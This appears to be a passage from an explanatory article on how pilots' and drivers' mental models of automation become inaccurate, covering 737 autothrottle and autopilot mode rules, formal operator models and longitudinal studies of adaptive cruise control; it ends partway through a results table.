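# Operators' inaccurate mental models, and how to update formal models of people and machines that learn

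## Operators, mental models and what makes a model inaccurate

An operator is a person who supervises, directs or relies on an automated system. Airline pilots with an autopilot, drivers with adaptive cruise control and people who take advice from an AI system are all operators. Few operators know how the machine works inside. They predict what it will do next using a mental model, which is what they believe about its rules and behaviour. When the model is inaccurate, the predictions fail. Much of the early evidence on such failures comes from airline cockpits, where computers took over a good part of the flying in the 1980s.

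One of the clearest cases is an aborted take-off in the Boeing 737-300. Javaux (1998), in *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results*, describes how the autothrottle, which manages engine thrust, behaves as the aircraft gathers speed. Above 64 knots, it has finished setting take-off thrust and keeps it constant. A pilot who then pulls the thrust levers back to idle gets manual control, and the engines slow down. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still increasing thrust to the take-off setting. Pulling the levers to idle does not switch it off, and if the pilot lets go, the levers move forward again while the crew is trying to stop. The correct procedure at low speed therefore has an extra step, which is to disconnect the autothrottle before pulling the levers back.

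Pilots usually practise aborted take-offs in the simulator at high speed, when the manoeuvre is most dangerous because the runway is running out. A pilot who has practised only these learns that pulling the thrust levers to idle is enough. Every training session confirms this belief, even though it is wrong below 64 knots.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, questioned 20 airline pilots in a 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had flown computerised cockpits in service for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their conversion training. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Sixteen described the high-speed procedure and did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three of them realised that they had missed a step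 and two were unsure. The other four pilots gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

The pilots described the manoeuvre rather than flying it, so the figures do not show how many would have failed to control the levers. The figures also combine two problems. Sarter and Woods judged that 13 of the 20 did not understand how the autothrottle works during take-off, while another three knew the sequence of modes but could not apply it to the case. A wrong action alone is therefore weak evidence of a wrong mental model.

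### Modes, surprises and state machines

A mode is a state in which a machine follows a particular set of rules. The 737-300's autothrottle is in a mode called N1, after the engine speed it aims for, below 64 knots and in throttle hold above 64 knots. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) defines an automation surprise as an event in which an automated system behaves differently than its operator expects. Levers creeping forward during an aborted take-off would be an example.

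To study surprises before they happen, analysts write formal models: descriptions in a mathematical or logical notation exact enough that anyone can calculate what follows from them. The kind that matters most for this subject is the state machine, which consists of states and labelled transitions between them. The autothrottle makes a small example. Draw two circles, and write "N1" in the left one and "throttle hold" in the right one. An arrow runs from left to right with the label "speed reaches 64 knots". Each circle also has an arrow that leaves it and curls back to it. On N1 the label reads "pilot pulls levers to idle and lets go: levers advance". On throttle hold it reads "pilot pulls levers to idle and lets go: levers stay". (The disconnect switch would need a third circle.)

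A pilot who has practised only at high speed has a simpler drawing in mind, with one circle and one loop, in which the levers stay where the pilot pulls them. The two drawings predict the same results above 64 knots, but below that speed they predict different results for the same action, and this difference is what surprises the pilot. Rushby proposed writing down both the machine and the mental model in this form and having a computer search for sequences of events that make them diverge.

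### Prediction and trust

A mental model is easy to confuse with trust, the operator's willingness to rely on the machine, but they can vary independently. The two unsure pilots in the study by Sarter and Woods said that they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case". They had little confidence in the autothrottle at that moment and no rule for predicting what it would do. Sarter and Woods doubted that this caution would have helped, because a pilot who does not know that the levers will advance has no reason to expect to have to hold them.

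Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, found the same mixture in people who used pocket calculators. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need it, and some described the habit as superstition. The extra presses took almost no effort, and they meant that people did not have to remember which calculator had which rule. Norman concluded that people often accept extra physical work in exchange for one simple rule that covers several devices.

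Boeing has made a similar trade for the rejected take-off. According to the company's training manual, as quoted by a contributor to the pilots' forum thread *737 High speed rejected take off actions and AT disengage action*, crews should disengage the autothrottle for every rejected take-off for consistency, although above the threshold the levers would stay at idle anyway. A pilot who follows this instruction stops safely even without an accurate mental model. But the same contributor reported that in the simulator, pilots at high speed often pressed the disconnect switch before they closed the levers, and that the delay of one or two seconds added 200 to 300 feet to the stopping distance. Another pilot replied that anyone with proper training does both at once.

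### Five kinds of error

No operator has a complete model of a large system because, as Moses and Shamo (2013) point out in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, it has too many possible behaviours for anyone to know them all. A gap in the operator's model becomes an inaccuracy that matters when it leads to a wrong prediction, or no prediction, in a situation that can arise.

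Javaux wrote out the 44 rules by which four of the 737's autopilot modes switch on and off. The full set of modes would have well over a hundred. Each rule has a context, one or more triggering conditions and a result. For example, if the autopilot is levelling off towards a selected altitude (context) and the pilot selects a new altitude more than 100 feet away from the old one (conditions), the autopilot goes into vertical speed mode (result). An operator can lack a whole rule, lose part of it, or hold a false one, and Javaux found all three errors among pilots. Two more errors arise when the rule is, or once was, correct.

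A missing rule leaves the operator with no expectation at all. In vertical speed mode, the 737's autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb. If the climb is too steep for the engines and the airspeed falls more than about 5 knots below its target, the autopilot abandons the chosen rate and automatically switches to another mode to recover the speed. A pilot who doesn't know this rule would not expect the change. Sarter and Woods asked their 20 pilots what happens after an excessive rate of climb in this mode. Eleven could not say: all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots.

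A rule that lacks one of its conditions is more dangerous, because it works nearly every time. In the aborted take-off, the rule "pull the levers to idle" lacked the condition "above 64 knots". Another example is the button that makes the aircraft hold its present altitude, which works except when the autopilot is already following the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Javaux reports pilots on final approach pressing the button again and again, without effect. The condition had held on almost every earlier occasion, and people tend to forget such conditions with experience.

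An operator who believes a false rule expects a specific response that the machine never gives. Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's beams. Six wrongly thought that they could press the approach button again, and five wrongly thought that they could select another vertical mode. If an air traffic controller ordered a turn at that point to avoid a collision, the crew would have no time for failed attempts.

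It is not always clear whether a mental model contains a false rule or is missing a condition. After a go-around (an abandoned landing, in which the aircraft climbs away), some pilots expect the autopilot to level off at the selected altitude, as it does when it climbs in other modes. It does so only if that altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began, and if the trim of the tail is within limits. One can describe the pilots' belief as a rule that lacks these two conditions, or as a general rule that they have applied to a mode where it does not hold. Javaux thinks both processes contribute. Either way, the aircraft may climb through the altitude where the crew expects it to level off.

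An operator can also know all the rules but apply the wrong ones because of a mistaken belief about the machine's current state. Moses and Shamo separate what an operator reads from the displays at a given moment from the rules the operator has learned; a prediction needs both. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, changed only the current state. Airline pilots flew simulated approaches in a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent. On one approach an experimenter secretly triggered the vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft began to sink too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well off its path. They could have missed it even if they knew all the rules correctly. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources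 of mode confusion*, attribute mode confusion to inaccurate mental models, which is too narrow unless the mental model includes the operator's belief about the current mode.

In real incidents, different kinds of error occur together. *Boeing 737-8K5, G-FDZS* (2024), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes a take-off from Bristol in March 2024. The autothrottle disengaged at the start of the take-off. One pilot switched it back on at once, and both believed that it was now setting the thrust. It had returned only to a standby mode in which its motors have no power. The engines stayed at 84.5% of their reference speed instead of 92.8%, and the aircraft crossed the end of the runway at a height of about 10 feet. The commander had 4,500 hours on the type. The crew was wrong about the autothrottle's current state. The AAIB adds that they did not fully understand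 what the switch would do, which is a gap in the rules of their mental model. Both had recently flown almost nothing but the newer 737 MAX, where about 85% would have been normal for that take-off, so the gauge reading may not have looked odd.

The last kind of error is a rule that was once true. According to the AAIB, throttle hold begins at 84 knots on the 737-800. A pilot who correctly learned "64 knots" on the 737-300 and then moved to the 737-800 would expect the levers to stay at idle at 70 knots, but they would advance. New software on the same aircraft can have the same effect, so regulators may ask for new training. The FAA's *737 FSB Report* (2022) sets out the training 737 MAX pilots need after a change to the aircraft's flight-control software.

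Such errors are much more common for some events than for others. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by the automation. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% for the hardest case to 86% for the easiest. A single score for the accuracy of pilots' mental models would hide most of this variation.

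### The machine, the mental model and the analyst's two descriptions

Anyone who analyses these errors formally has to distinguish four things, to which Norman gave symbols. The machine is *t*, and the operator's mental model of it is M(*t*). The analyst has full access to neither and works with descriptions of them. The machine model, C(*t*), describes the machine, and the operator model, C(M(*t*)), describes what the operator thinks.

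| | Norman's symbol | In the take-off example | What makes it outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | *t* | The autothrottle of a particular aircraft | Nothing; the other three have to follow it, directly or indirectly |
| Mental model | M(*t*) | What a particular pilot expects the levers to do | A change in the machine |
| Machine model | C(*t*) | The drawing with two circles | A change in the machine |
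| Operator model | C(M(*t*)) | The drawing with one circle, which the analyst attributes to the pilot | A change in the pilot's mental model |

Both descriptions can be wrong from the start. Javaux began with the airline's operations manual but found it sometimes incomplete, incoherent or wrong, so writing the 44 rules also required a maintenance manual, interviews with instructors and a maintenance engineer, and simulator sessions. Norman saw no substitute for experiments with users when describing the operator model. An analyst who had copied the operator model from the procedure for low-speed aborts would have been wrong about 16 of the 20 pilots Sarter and Woods questioned.

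Even if both descriptions are correct when the analyst writes them, either can go out of date. Suppose the machine model has throttle hold starting at 64 knots, and the operator model describes pilots who know this. The analyst proves that whenever such a pilot expects the levers to stay at idle, they stay. The airline then replaces its 737-300s with 737-800s and retrains nobody on this point. The operator model still describes the pilots accurately, but the machine model is out of date, and the guarantee fails between 64 and 84 knots. Alternatively, the airline keeps its aircraft, and after some years without a low-speed abort the pilots forget the 64-knot rule. The operator model is then out of date, and the guarantee fails at every speed below 64 knots, even though the machine model is still accurate.

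In both cases each step of the proof remains valid, but the proof relates two descriptions and applies to the real cockpit only while both are accurate. The opposite error is also possible. If the airline teaches its pilots the new threshold and the analyst updates only the machine model, the calculation will predict surprises that no longer happen.

Unlike a changed threshold, which can be traced in the manufacturer's documents, a change in a pilot's mental model leaves no record, and asking pilots whether they understand the system does not reliably reveal it. After the session in Sarter and Woods's study, one participant said, "I never knew that I did not know this." When Sarter and Woods compared their results with earlier surveys, they found more problems, and more serious ones, than the pilots' answers had suggested.

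## How experience strips rules from a pilot's mental model

If pilots cannot report the gaps in their own mental models, an analyst needs another way to find them. Javaux proposed predicting the gaps from the autopilot's rules and how often a pilot meets each one. The idea is that ordinary flying leaves pilots with a shorter set of rules than the autopilot follows, and that the shortening is regular enough to predict. If so, an analyst could derive the operator model from the machine model and look for likely surprises before the autopilot is built.

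### The errors to explain

Javaux set out to explain errors reported mainly by Sarter and Woods, who surveyed pilots and watched pilots in training before they questioned the 20 pilots in the simulator. They sent the survey to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that there were still modes and features of the flight management system (the computer system that plans and flies the route) that they did not understand. Confidence rose with experience, as 28% of pilots with less than 1,200 hours in airline service on the aircraft disagreed with the statement, compared with 67% of those with more.

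In twenty-eight reports, pilots described being surprised by mode changes that the autopilot had made by itself, most often the switch out of vertical speed mode to protect the airspeed. Six reports concerned surprises with the automatic approach mode. In one of these, a controller told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn left 90 degrees. They tried altitude hold and heading select, but neither mode would engage, so they eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems. Fifty-four reports concerned a problem unrelated to the pilots' memory. The computer rejected data because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and the required format differed between them.

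In the training study, Sarter and Woods observed ten crews over 15 simulator sessions as they converted to the 737-300. Basic problems, such as typing data in the wrong format, almost disappeared after the early sessions. In later sessions, the trainees' errors and questions concerned how the modes worked together and matched what experienced pilots had reported in the survey. The trainees had not yet flown the aircraft in service, so at least some of the gaps existed before routine flying could have caused them.

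The 20 pilots in the simulator showed the same contrast between common and rare situations. Fewer than six had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. But only five could tell Sarter and Woods that the go-around mode becomes available below 2,000 feet during a landing. Eight knew it depended on reaching a certain altitude but could not say which. Three thought it became available when the aircraft captured the radio beam that guides the descent, and four had no idea.

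### Two kinds of frequency

The 44 rules cover altitude hold, altitude acquire (leveling off at a selected altitude), level change (climbing or descending to a new one) and vertical speed. The 737 has about 20 modes in all and the Airbus A340 has 42, according to a later talk by Javaux (2005), *Conception des pilotes automatiques et Facteurs Humains*.

Each rule is a Boolean expression, which joins conditions with AND, OR and NOT and comes out either true or false. The rule about selecting a new altitude while the autopilot is levelling off looks like this:

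(altitude acquire is active) AND (selected altitude changes) AND (change exceeds 100 feet) → vertical speed mode engages

Javaux first tried to measure how hard a rule is from its form alone. To find out whether a rule applies, a pilot checks its conditions in turn and can stop at the first false one. Suppose a rule has three conditions, each as likely to be true as false. The pilot always checks the first, checks the second half of the time, and checks the third a quarter of the time, for an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 checks. A computer program calculated this average for all 44 rules. The hardest were the rules for engaging altitude hold, level change and vertical speed, each of which needs many extra steps during an automatic approach. Pilots do have trouble with these rules, but the average doesn't predict what kind of mistake they will make, so Javaux turned to other explanations.

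In real flying, some conditions are true almost every time, rather than half the time. The new explanation starts from that fact and uses two quantities. The *rule frequency* is how often a rule comes into play, in normal operations or in simulator training. The *conditional frequency* of a condition within a rule is the share of the pilot's uses of the rule in which that condition is true. The two are independent, so a pilot may use one rule once in several years and find all its conditions true, or use another every day and occasionally find one of its conditions false.

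### How a condition disappears

Javaux calls the effect of these frequencies on memory *frequential simplification*. A low rule frequency leaves a weak memory trace, so the pilot cannot recall the conditions exactly or does not know that the rule exists. For example, pilots rarely let the airspeed fall far enough to trigger the switch out of vertical speed mode. When a conditional frequency is high, the pilot remembers the rule well but drops the condition that is nearly always true.

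The rule for altitude hold shows how this works. The autopilot follows this version:

(pilot presses the altitude hold switch) AND NOT (glideslope mode is active) → altitude hold engages

Glideslope mode is the part of the automatic approach that follows the radio beam down to the runway. Pilots engage altitude hold several times on a normal flight, so the rule frequency is high. They hardly ever want it during the final descent, so the condition "glideslope mode is not active" has a frequency close to one. Over time it drops out, and the pilot is left with a shorter rule:

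(pilot presses the altitude hold switch) → altitude hold engages

| When the pilot presses the switch | What the autopilot does | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Glideslope mode is off | Holds the present altitude | Holds the present altitude |
| Glideslope mode is active | Continues the descent | Holds the present altitude |

Nothing corrects the mistake, because the short rule almost always works. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot presses the switch three times per flight and glideslope mode is active on one press in 3,000. The short rule then fails about once in 1,000 flights, and it saves the pilot a check on every press. Each success seems to confirm the rule, because a pilot who no longer checks the glideslope mode can't notice that it mattered. This may partly explain why confidence rose so much with experience in the survey.

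When the exception does occur, even a pilot who remembers the rule must first get out of glideslope mode, which has its own rules. The pilot can press the go-around switches, which he or she may strongly want to avoid, or retune the radio receiver. The third way is to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors (the display bars that show what attitude to fly), re-engage the autopilot and then press altitude hold. Javaux calls combining rules in this way *rule chaining* and treats it as a separate source of error, since a pilot who remembers every condition may still fail to put the steps together in time.

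The answers that Sarter and Woods collected fit this mixture better than forgetting alone. Three of the 20 pilots knew all three ways out of the approach mode, three knew two of them, and seven knew none. The remaining seven named at least one method that works and at least one that does not. The shortened rule would lead pilots to select another vertical mode, such as altitude hold, but only five made that mistake. The seven who knew no way out may have remembered that switching modes would not work but lacked a plan. The frequencies also do not explain why the pilots differed so much, since presumably very few of them had ever needed altitude hold on the glideslope.

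### How similar rules merge

The other process is *inferential simplification*. People look for patterns in what they have to remember, and a pilot who knows several similar rules may replace them with one general rule. Often this does no harm. For example, if a pilot pushes or pulls the control column hard enough, the autopilot leaves whichever of the four modes it was in and lets the pilot set the climb or descent with the column. A pilot who remembers this as one general rule, instead of a separate rule for each mode, will always be right.

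The trouble begins when a rule resembles the others but has extra conditions. In take-off, level change and vertical speed modes, the autopilot switches to altitude acquire as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. A pilot can easily generalise from these:

(any vertical mode is active) AND (aircraft nears the selected altitude) → altitude acquire engages

The go-around mode looks like another case. It is a vertical mode, it is much like the take-off mode, and it often does end with the aircraft levelling off at the selected altitude. But the autopilot's actual rule is longer:

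(go-around mode is active) AND (selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began) AND (tail trim is within limits) AND (aircraft nears the selected altitude) → altitude acquire engages

Frequential simplification wears this rule down too. Go-arounds are rare, so the memory of the whole rule is weak. At most airports the altitude for an abandoned landing is high enough to satisfy the 1,000-foot condition, and the trim is usually within limits. Without those two conditions, the rule reads:

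(go-around mode is active) AND (aircraft nears the selected altitude) → altitude acquire engages

The pilot gets this same result by putting "go-around mode" into the general rule. Dropping the conditions and over-applying the pattern lead to the same false belief, and the pilot remembers the real rule too faintly to be likely to notice the mistake. Having two processes that produce the same error makes it more likely, but nobody can tell from the error alone which process produced it. To separate them, an experimenter would need rules that have nearly constant conditions and no similar neighbours, or rules that have similar neighbours but varying conditions.

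The cockpit does little to correct this gap in the pilot's mental model. If the trim is out of limits, a steady red light comes on at the edge of the pilot's view while most of the pilot's attention is on the main attitude display. Javaux recommends instead that when a condition is almost always true, the display should make it conspicuous when the condition is false, because pilots are least likely to think of such conditions.

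### How strong the evidence is

Javaux took the frequencies from interviews with instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena, some of whom rarely flew in normal service. Javaux called the method inaccurate and planned to give a systematic questionnaire to five or six instructors who flew often. Ideally, the frequencies would have come from observing real flights and logging data from the aircraft over long periods.

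The two simplifications, together with rule chaining and the design of the controls and displays, accounted for "most if not all" of the difficulties that instructors and earlier studies had reported. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, because Javaux already knew the errors when proposing the explanations, and with four to choose from, it was easy to find one that fit. In several cases, Javaux predicted a difficulty that nobody had mentioned, and the Sabena instructors then confirmed it. These cases are better evidence, but there is no count of them or of failed predictions, and the instructors worked for the airline that had supplied the frequency estimates.

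The method also left much to the analyst's judgement. It set no threshold for how close to 1 a conditional frequency must be before pilots drop the condition, or for how rare a rule must be before they forget it. Two analysts could therefore start from the same 44 rules and arrive at different operator models. Javaux planned to replace this judgement with an algorithm and to check its predictions with multiple-choice tests and simulator experiments. Rushby later proposed automating the simplifications so that a computer could derive the operator model from the machine model.

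The results of Sarter and Woods allow a rough check of whether experience removes rules that pilots once knew. If it does, the experienced pilots in the simulator should have done worse than the trainees on rare rules, but they did not. There were major differences between the groups on only three tasks, including the question about the switch out of vertical speed mode, and the experienced pilots did better on all three. Experience made no major difference on the aborted take-off or the exit from approach mode.

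This suggests that many of the pilots never learned the rare rules properly and that flying in service did not teach them, although the groups were small and consisted of different people, so forgetting can't be ruled out. This is compatible with the theory, because a pilot might store a rule in its short form from the beginning. Frequent practice did help, as expected. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots.

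### Later studies of pilots

Following the same pilots over time is the natural way to tell whether they have forgotten something or never learned it. Hutchins (2007) did this in *Measuring Change in Pilots' Conceptual Understandings of Autoflight* with 15 pilots who were moving to the Airbus A320 from the DC-8, the Fokker 100 and the Boeing 737. All 15 gave an interview in the first days of training. Fourteen gave another after a few months of airline flying, 13 after about a year and seven after about 18 months. A researcher also rode in the cockpit for about half of the interviews.

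Hutchins counted how often the pilots used 22 terms related to the automation in the 336,000 words of interviews, and measured how similar the contexts of those terms were. The pilots mastered "selected" modes, in which they set a target directly, before "managed" modes, in which the computer works out the targets from the flight plan. They still did not fully understand the managed descent mode after 18 months, so their mental models were still developing during this period. But the study does not test the simplifications directly, because word counts cannot show whether a pilot has dropped a condition from a particular rule.

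The captains in Mauro and colleagues' study averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418. A pilot's rank, years of flying, total hours and recent hours did not predict how well they explained the automation's behaviour. One of the study's five cases is close to the rule about selecting a new altitude during levelling off. The autopilot has begun to capture an altitude when the controller assigns a new one below the aircraft. The pilot selects it, and the aircraft keeps climbing. Of the 89 pilots who received this case, 44 gave only acceptable explanations, 37 gave no acceptable ones and eight gave a mixture.

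If pilots steadily lost rules over thousands of hours, the captains should have done worse. The theory could still hold if pilots lose a condition early and more hours change nothing after that. Mauro and colleagues prefer another explanation for the differences between the cases: pilots understand the automation less well when it is more complex and when they cannot see the data it uses. They did not measure how often pilots meet each situation, so their results cannot separate the effects of complexity from those of rarity.

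Larger tests of the theory were possible. In 1999 and 2000, Javaux modelled the whole A340 autopilot for Airbus and studied how much of the model pilots knew, but the 2005 talk lists this work without giving results. Javaux and Sherry (1999) moved directly to a remedy. *How a cognitive tutor can improve pilot knowledge of mode transitions* describes a computer tutor meant to keep pilots from forgetting rarely used conditions and merging similar rules.

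### Putting the altered model into a simulation

Other researchers built the same kind of error into computer models of pilots. In *A Case Study for Using a Cognitive Model of Learned Carelessness*, Lüdtke and Möbus (2005) aimed to predict pilot errors automatically while a cockpit is still being designed. Their simulated pilot develops misconceptions about procedures through learned carelessness, the habit of skipping a precaution because skipping it has never led to harm. *Simulating perceptive processes of pilots to support system design* (2009) applies a related idea to attention. Its simulated pilot can miss an automatic mode change because it has learned from routine where to look, and the relevant instrument is somewhere else.

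Mamessier and Feigh, in *Simulating the Impact of Mental Models on Human Automation Interaction in Aviation* (2013), wanted to calculate how an inaccurate mental model affects a whole flight. Their simulation models the work separately from whoever performs it. The model of the work covers the aircraft's motion, the autopilot's mode rules, and the tasks, checks and decisions that the flight requires. The simulated pilot has limited attention and its own mental model.

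The simulated pilot's belief about each relevant quantity, such as altitude, is a normal distribution (a bell curve). The mean is the pilot's estimate, and the standard deviation is the pilot's uncertainty. The pilot updates the belief after reading an instrument and, between readings, by using a mental model to predict how the aircraft will move. A single bell curve cannot represent a pilot who is weighing two conflicting interpretations, so Mamessier and Feigh also allow curves with several peaks. Their example is Air France flight 447, whose crew wavered between believing that the aircraft was flying too fast and believing that it was stalling.

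The simulated pilot can attend to only a few things at once. When its list of current actions is full, it delays, interrupts or forgets new ones. A busy pilot therefore reads the instruments less often and depends more on the mental model, so errors in that model have more time to cause harm.

The pilot's version of the mode rules can differ from the autopilot's. Whoever sets up the simulation chooses which rules the pilot has learned in training, and further experience can then change them. To model this change, Mamessier and Feigh drew on Javaux (2002), *A method for predicting errors when interacting with finite state systems*, which describes it as implicit learning, or learning without intending to. Javaux uses Hebb's rule, a simple model from neuroscience in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together. Each mode change the pilot experiences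 updates the pilot's version of the mode rule.

In the altitude hold example, such a simulation could calculate how much height the aircraft loses before the pilot notices the error. Suppose the pilot's version of the rule lacks the glideslope condition, and a controller orders the aircraft to hold its altitude on final descent. The simulated pilot presses the switch and now believes that the altitude is constant, while the aircraft continues down. The error lasts until the pilot next reads the altimeter, and the delay depends on how busy the pilot is. An analyst could therefore simulate the same approach many times with different workloads and compare the height lost.

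Mamessier and Feigh's test case was an arrival at Los Angeles in which the flight management system flew the aircraft throughout and the pilot, who had basic training in flight dynamics, only monitored it. They left the quantitative analysis of implicit learning and a complete set of flight modes to future work. They also noted that the parameters of Hebb's rule still needed calibration with real data. Without calibrated values, the simulation can work out what happens when a condition is missing from a pilot's mental model, but it cannot predict when the pilot will lose that condition. Calibration would require repeatedly measuring what the same people believe about the same rules, which researchers have come closer to doing with drivers than with pilots.

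## How drivers' understanding changes over months of use

Several groups of researchers have questioned the same drivers repeatedly about one kind of system, usually adaptive cruise control (ACC). ACC holds the speed the driver sets, slowing down when necessary to keep a chosen distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can miss a stationary car or a motorcycle at the edge of the lane, and the driver then has to brake. The researchers did not change the system partway through, as a manufacturer might with a software update, so they could look for changes in the driver alone.

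A single session is too short to show how drivers' understanding changes over months of use. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), for example, acknowledges that its experiment on partly automated driving could not capture how people adapt over days.

### Scoring a mental model

Researchers usually measure drivers' understanding with a questionnaire. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, asked drivers to mark 20 statements as true or false. One false statement was that adaptive cruise control steers to keep the car in its lane. They also described three traffic situations and asked what the car would do. In one, the road curves, and a good answer is that the system may lose track of the car it is following and react to another that is now straight ahead.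 Of the 23 questions, eight were about what the system does and 15 were about its limits. The score is the percentage of correct answers, but someone who guesses will get about half of the true-or-false statements right.

A statement such as "ACC may not detect stopped vehicles" also states the limit, so the driver only has to recognise it. Drivers get no such prompt on the road, so a driver can score well and still not think of the limit in time. Carney and colleagues asked about a typical ACC, but their participants owned cars with different systems, so a driver could lose a point for an answer that was right for his or her own car.

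Confidence ratings distinguish a driver who is guessing from one who is sure of a false rule. Carney and colleagues used a scale from 1 (no confidence) to 4 (high confidence) and divided the average by four. A driver with no confidence in any answer therefore scores 25%, and a score of 80% does not mean that the driver expects to get 80% of the answers right. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) had drivers rate their agreement with 54 statements and their confidence in each rating, then combined both into one score. Such a score may rise when drivers merely become surer of things they already knew.

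Interviews and recordings of drivers thinking aloud can show why a driver holds a belief. They take a lot of time, so samples are small. The researcher also has to judge what the driver meant.

Researchers can also watch what drivers do when the system reaches a limit. In a simulator, Carney and colleagues measured how long drivers took to brake or to turn the wheel by more than five degrees. This kind of measure is closest to what matters for safety, but a driver who is watching the road will brake for a motorcycle whatever they believe about the sensors. In *From Concept to Action*, Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2024) distinguish the general mental model, which is a driver's stored knowledge, from the applied mental model, which is the understanding that guides action in a particular situation. They warn that the two may not agree, and propose measuring both in the same people by recording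 the general model before a simulated drive and then pausing the drive to ask what is going on.

Each method measures something different, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. In their workshop proposal *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) make the same complaint about research on AI systems. The safest comparisons are between answers to the same questions within one study.

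### What a first description does

Many drivers start with very little information. Pradhan and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which 40% of drivers had not read the owner's manual and the other 60% had read only part of it. Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems tested the effect of a poor description in an experiment published in 2013. They gave three groups of 17 people different descriptions of the same ACC. The correct description included the system's problems, the idealised one left them out, and the incorrect one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

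According to Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* (2015), the mental models of all three groups moved towards those of the correctly informed drivers. People who had read the idealised description discovered the problems it left out by experiencing them, while those who had read about imaginary problems tended to stop believing in them.

Beggiato and Krems also gave the drivers a visual side task, on the assumption that someone who expects trouble will pay less attention to the task. The correctly informed drivers cut back on it when a problem was likely. The drivers with the idealised description did so only after they had encountered the problem once. The side-task results are better evidence than the questionnaire alone, because they show that the drivers acted on what they had learned.

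Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group and in the group told about imaginary problems, though the latter started lower. In the idealised group, trust fell throughout, even as the drivers' mental models became more accurate.

The experiment suggests that drivers correct an error when they meet the situation that exposes it. The idealised group could learn because the simulated road contained problems that their description had omitted. On an easier road, they would presumably have kept both the false belief and their trust.

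A later simulator experiment, *The impact of a priori information on drivers' mental models*, produced a similar result with more advanced automation. One group read about all the limits they would encounter and every condition for switching the system on. The other group read about only a third of each. After driving for thirty minutes, the partly informed drivers understood the system as well as the fully informed drivers had before they set off. The two groups took over control from the car equally quickly and well.

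### Limits that drivers never meet

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) reports a study done on the road rather than in a simulator. Fifteen drivers with no experience of ACC read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed the power law of learning. In a simple form of this law, the level after *n* drives is *a* × *n*^*b*, where *a* is the level after the first drive and *b* is a number between 0 and 1. Every doubling of *n* multiplies the level by the same factor, so the second drive alone raises it by the same proportion as drives six to ten together. The curves levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and 3.5 hours of driving.

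Limits that drivers had read about but not encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. In the simulator, the same process had helped drivers by removing imaginary problems. Drivers cannot tell a false warning from a true warning about a rare event by experience alone, because nothing happens in either case. Pilots who forget a rare exception to an autopilot rule are in a similar position.

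The fixed route may also explain part of the levelling off. Drivers encounter few new situations after five drives on the same road, and they might have kept learning for longer on different roads.

Drivers can become less aware of a system's limits much faster than this. Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth (2025), in *Mental Model Evolvement During Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems*, studied Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that drives the car by itself under certain conditions. The driver may look away from the road but must take over when prompted. Twenty-nine people with no experience of such systems answered a questionnaire before they had any information, after a short instructional video, and again after a drive on a German motorway.

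Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth scored accuracy (roughly, whether the drivers' beliefs were right) separately from completeness (how much of the system those beliefs covered). The video improved both, even for some limits it did not explicitly mention. The drive then raised accuracy further but lowered completeness, especially for limits the drivers had not encountered on the road. A score that combined the two could have hidden this loss. The loss occurred during a single drive, so forgetting over weeks cannot explain it. Perhaps the drivers were answering from what they had just seen.

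Both research teams recommend reminding drivers of rare limits. Beggiato and colleagues suggest that a tutoring system in the car could do this periodically.

### Six months with a new car

The researchers chose the road in these experiments, whereas Carney and colleagues studied people driving their own cars. They recruited 39 drivers who had bought their first car with ACC within the previous six weeks, and gave them the questionnaire six times over six months. Two of the drivers dropped out.

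Among the other 37 drivers, the average score rose from 68.6% to 74.9%, an increase that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their confidence rose from 70.6% to 84.1%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). At the start, they correctly answered 89.5% of the questions about what the system does, and this figure barely changed. Their score on questions about its limits rose from 57.5% to 64.5% by week 4, but only to 65.9% over the next five months, while their confidence rose by almost five points.

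Carney and colleagues then used a clustering algorithm to sort the drivers into four groups by their final score and confidence. The starting values in this table are calculated from the final values and the changes they report.

| Group at six months | Drivers | Score, start → end | Confidence, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong knowledge, confident | 10 | 75% → 91% | 74% → 94% |
| Strong knowledge, less confident | 8 | 63% → 88% | 72% → 75% |
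| Weak knowledge, confident | 12 | 71% → 67% | 71% → 90% |
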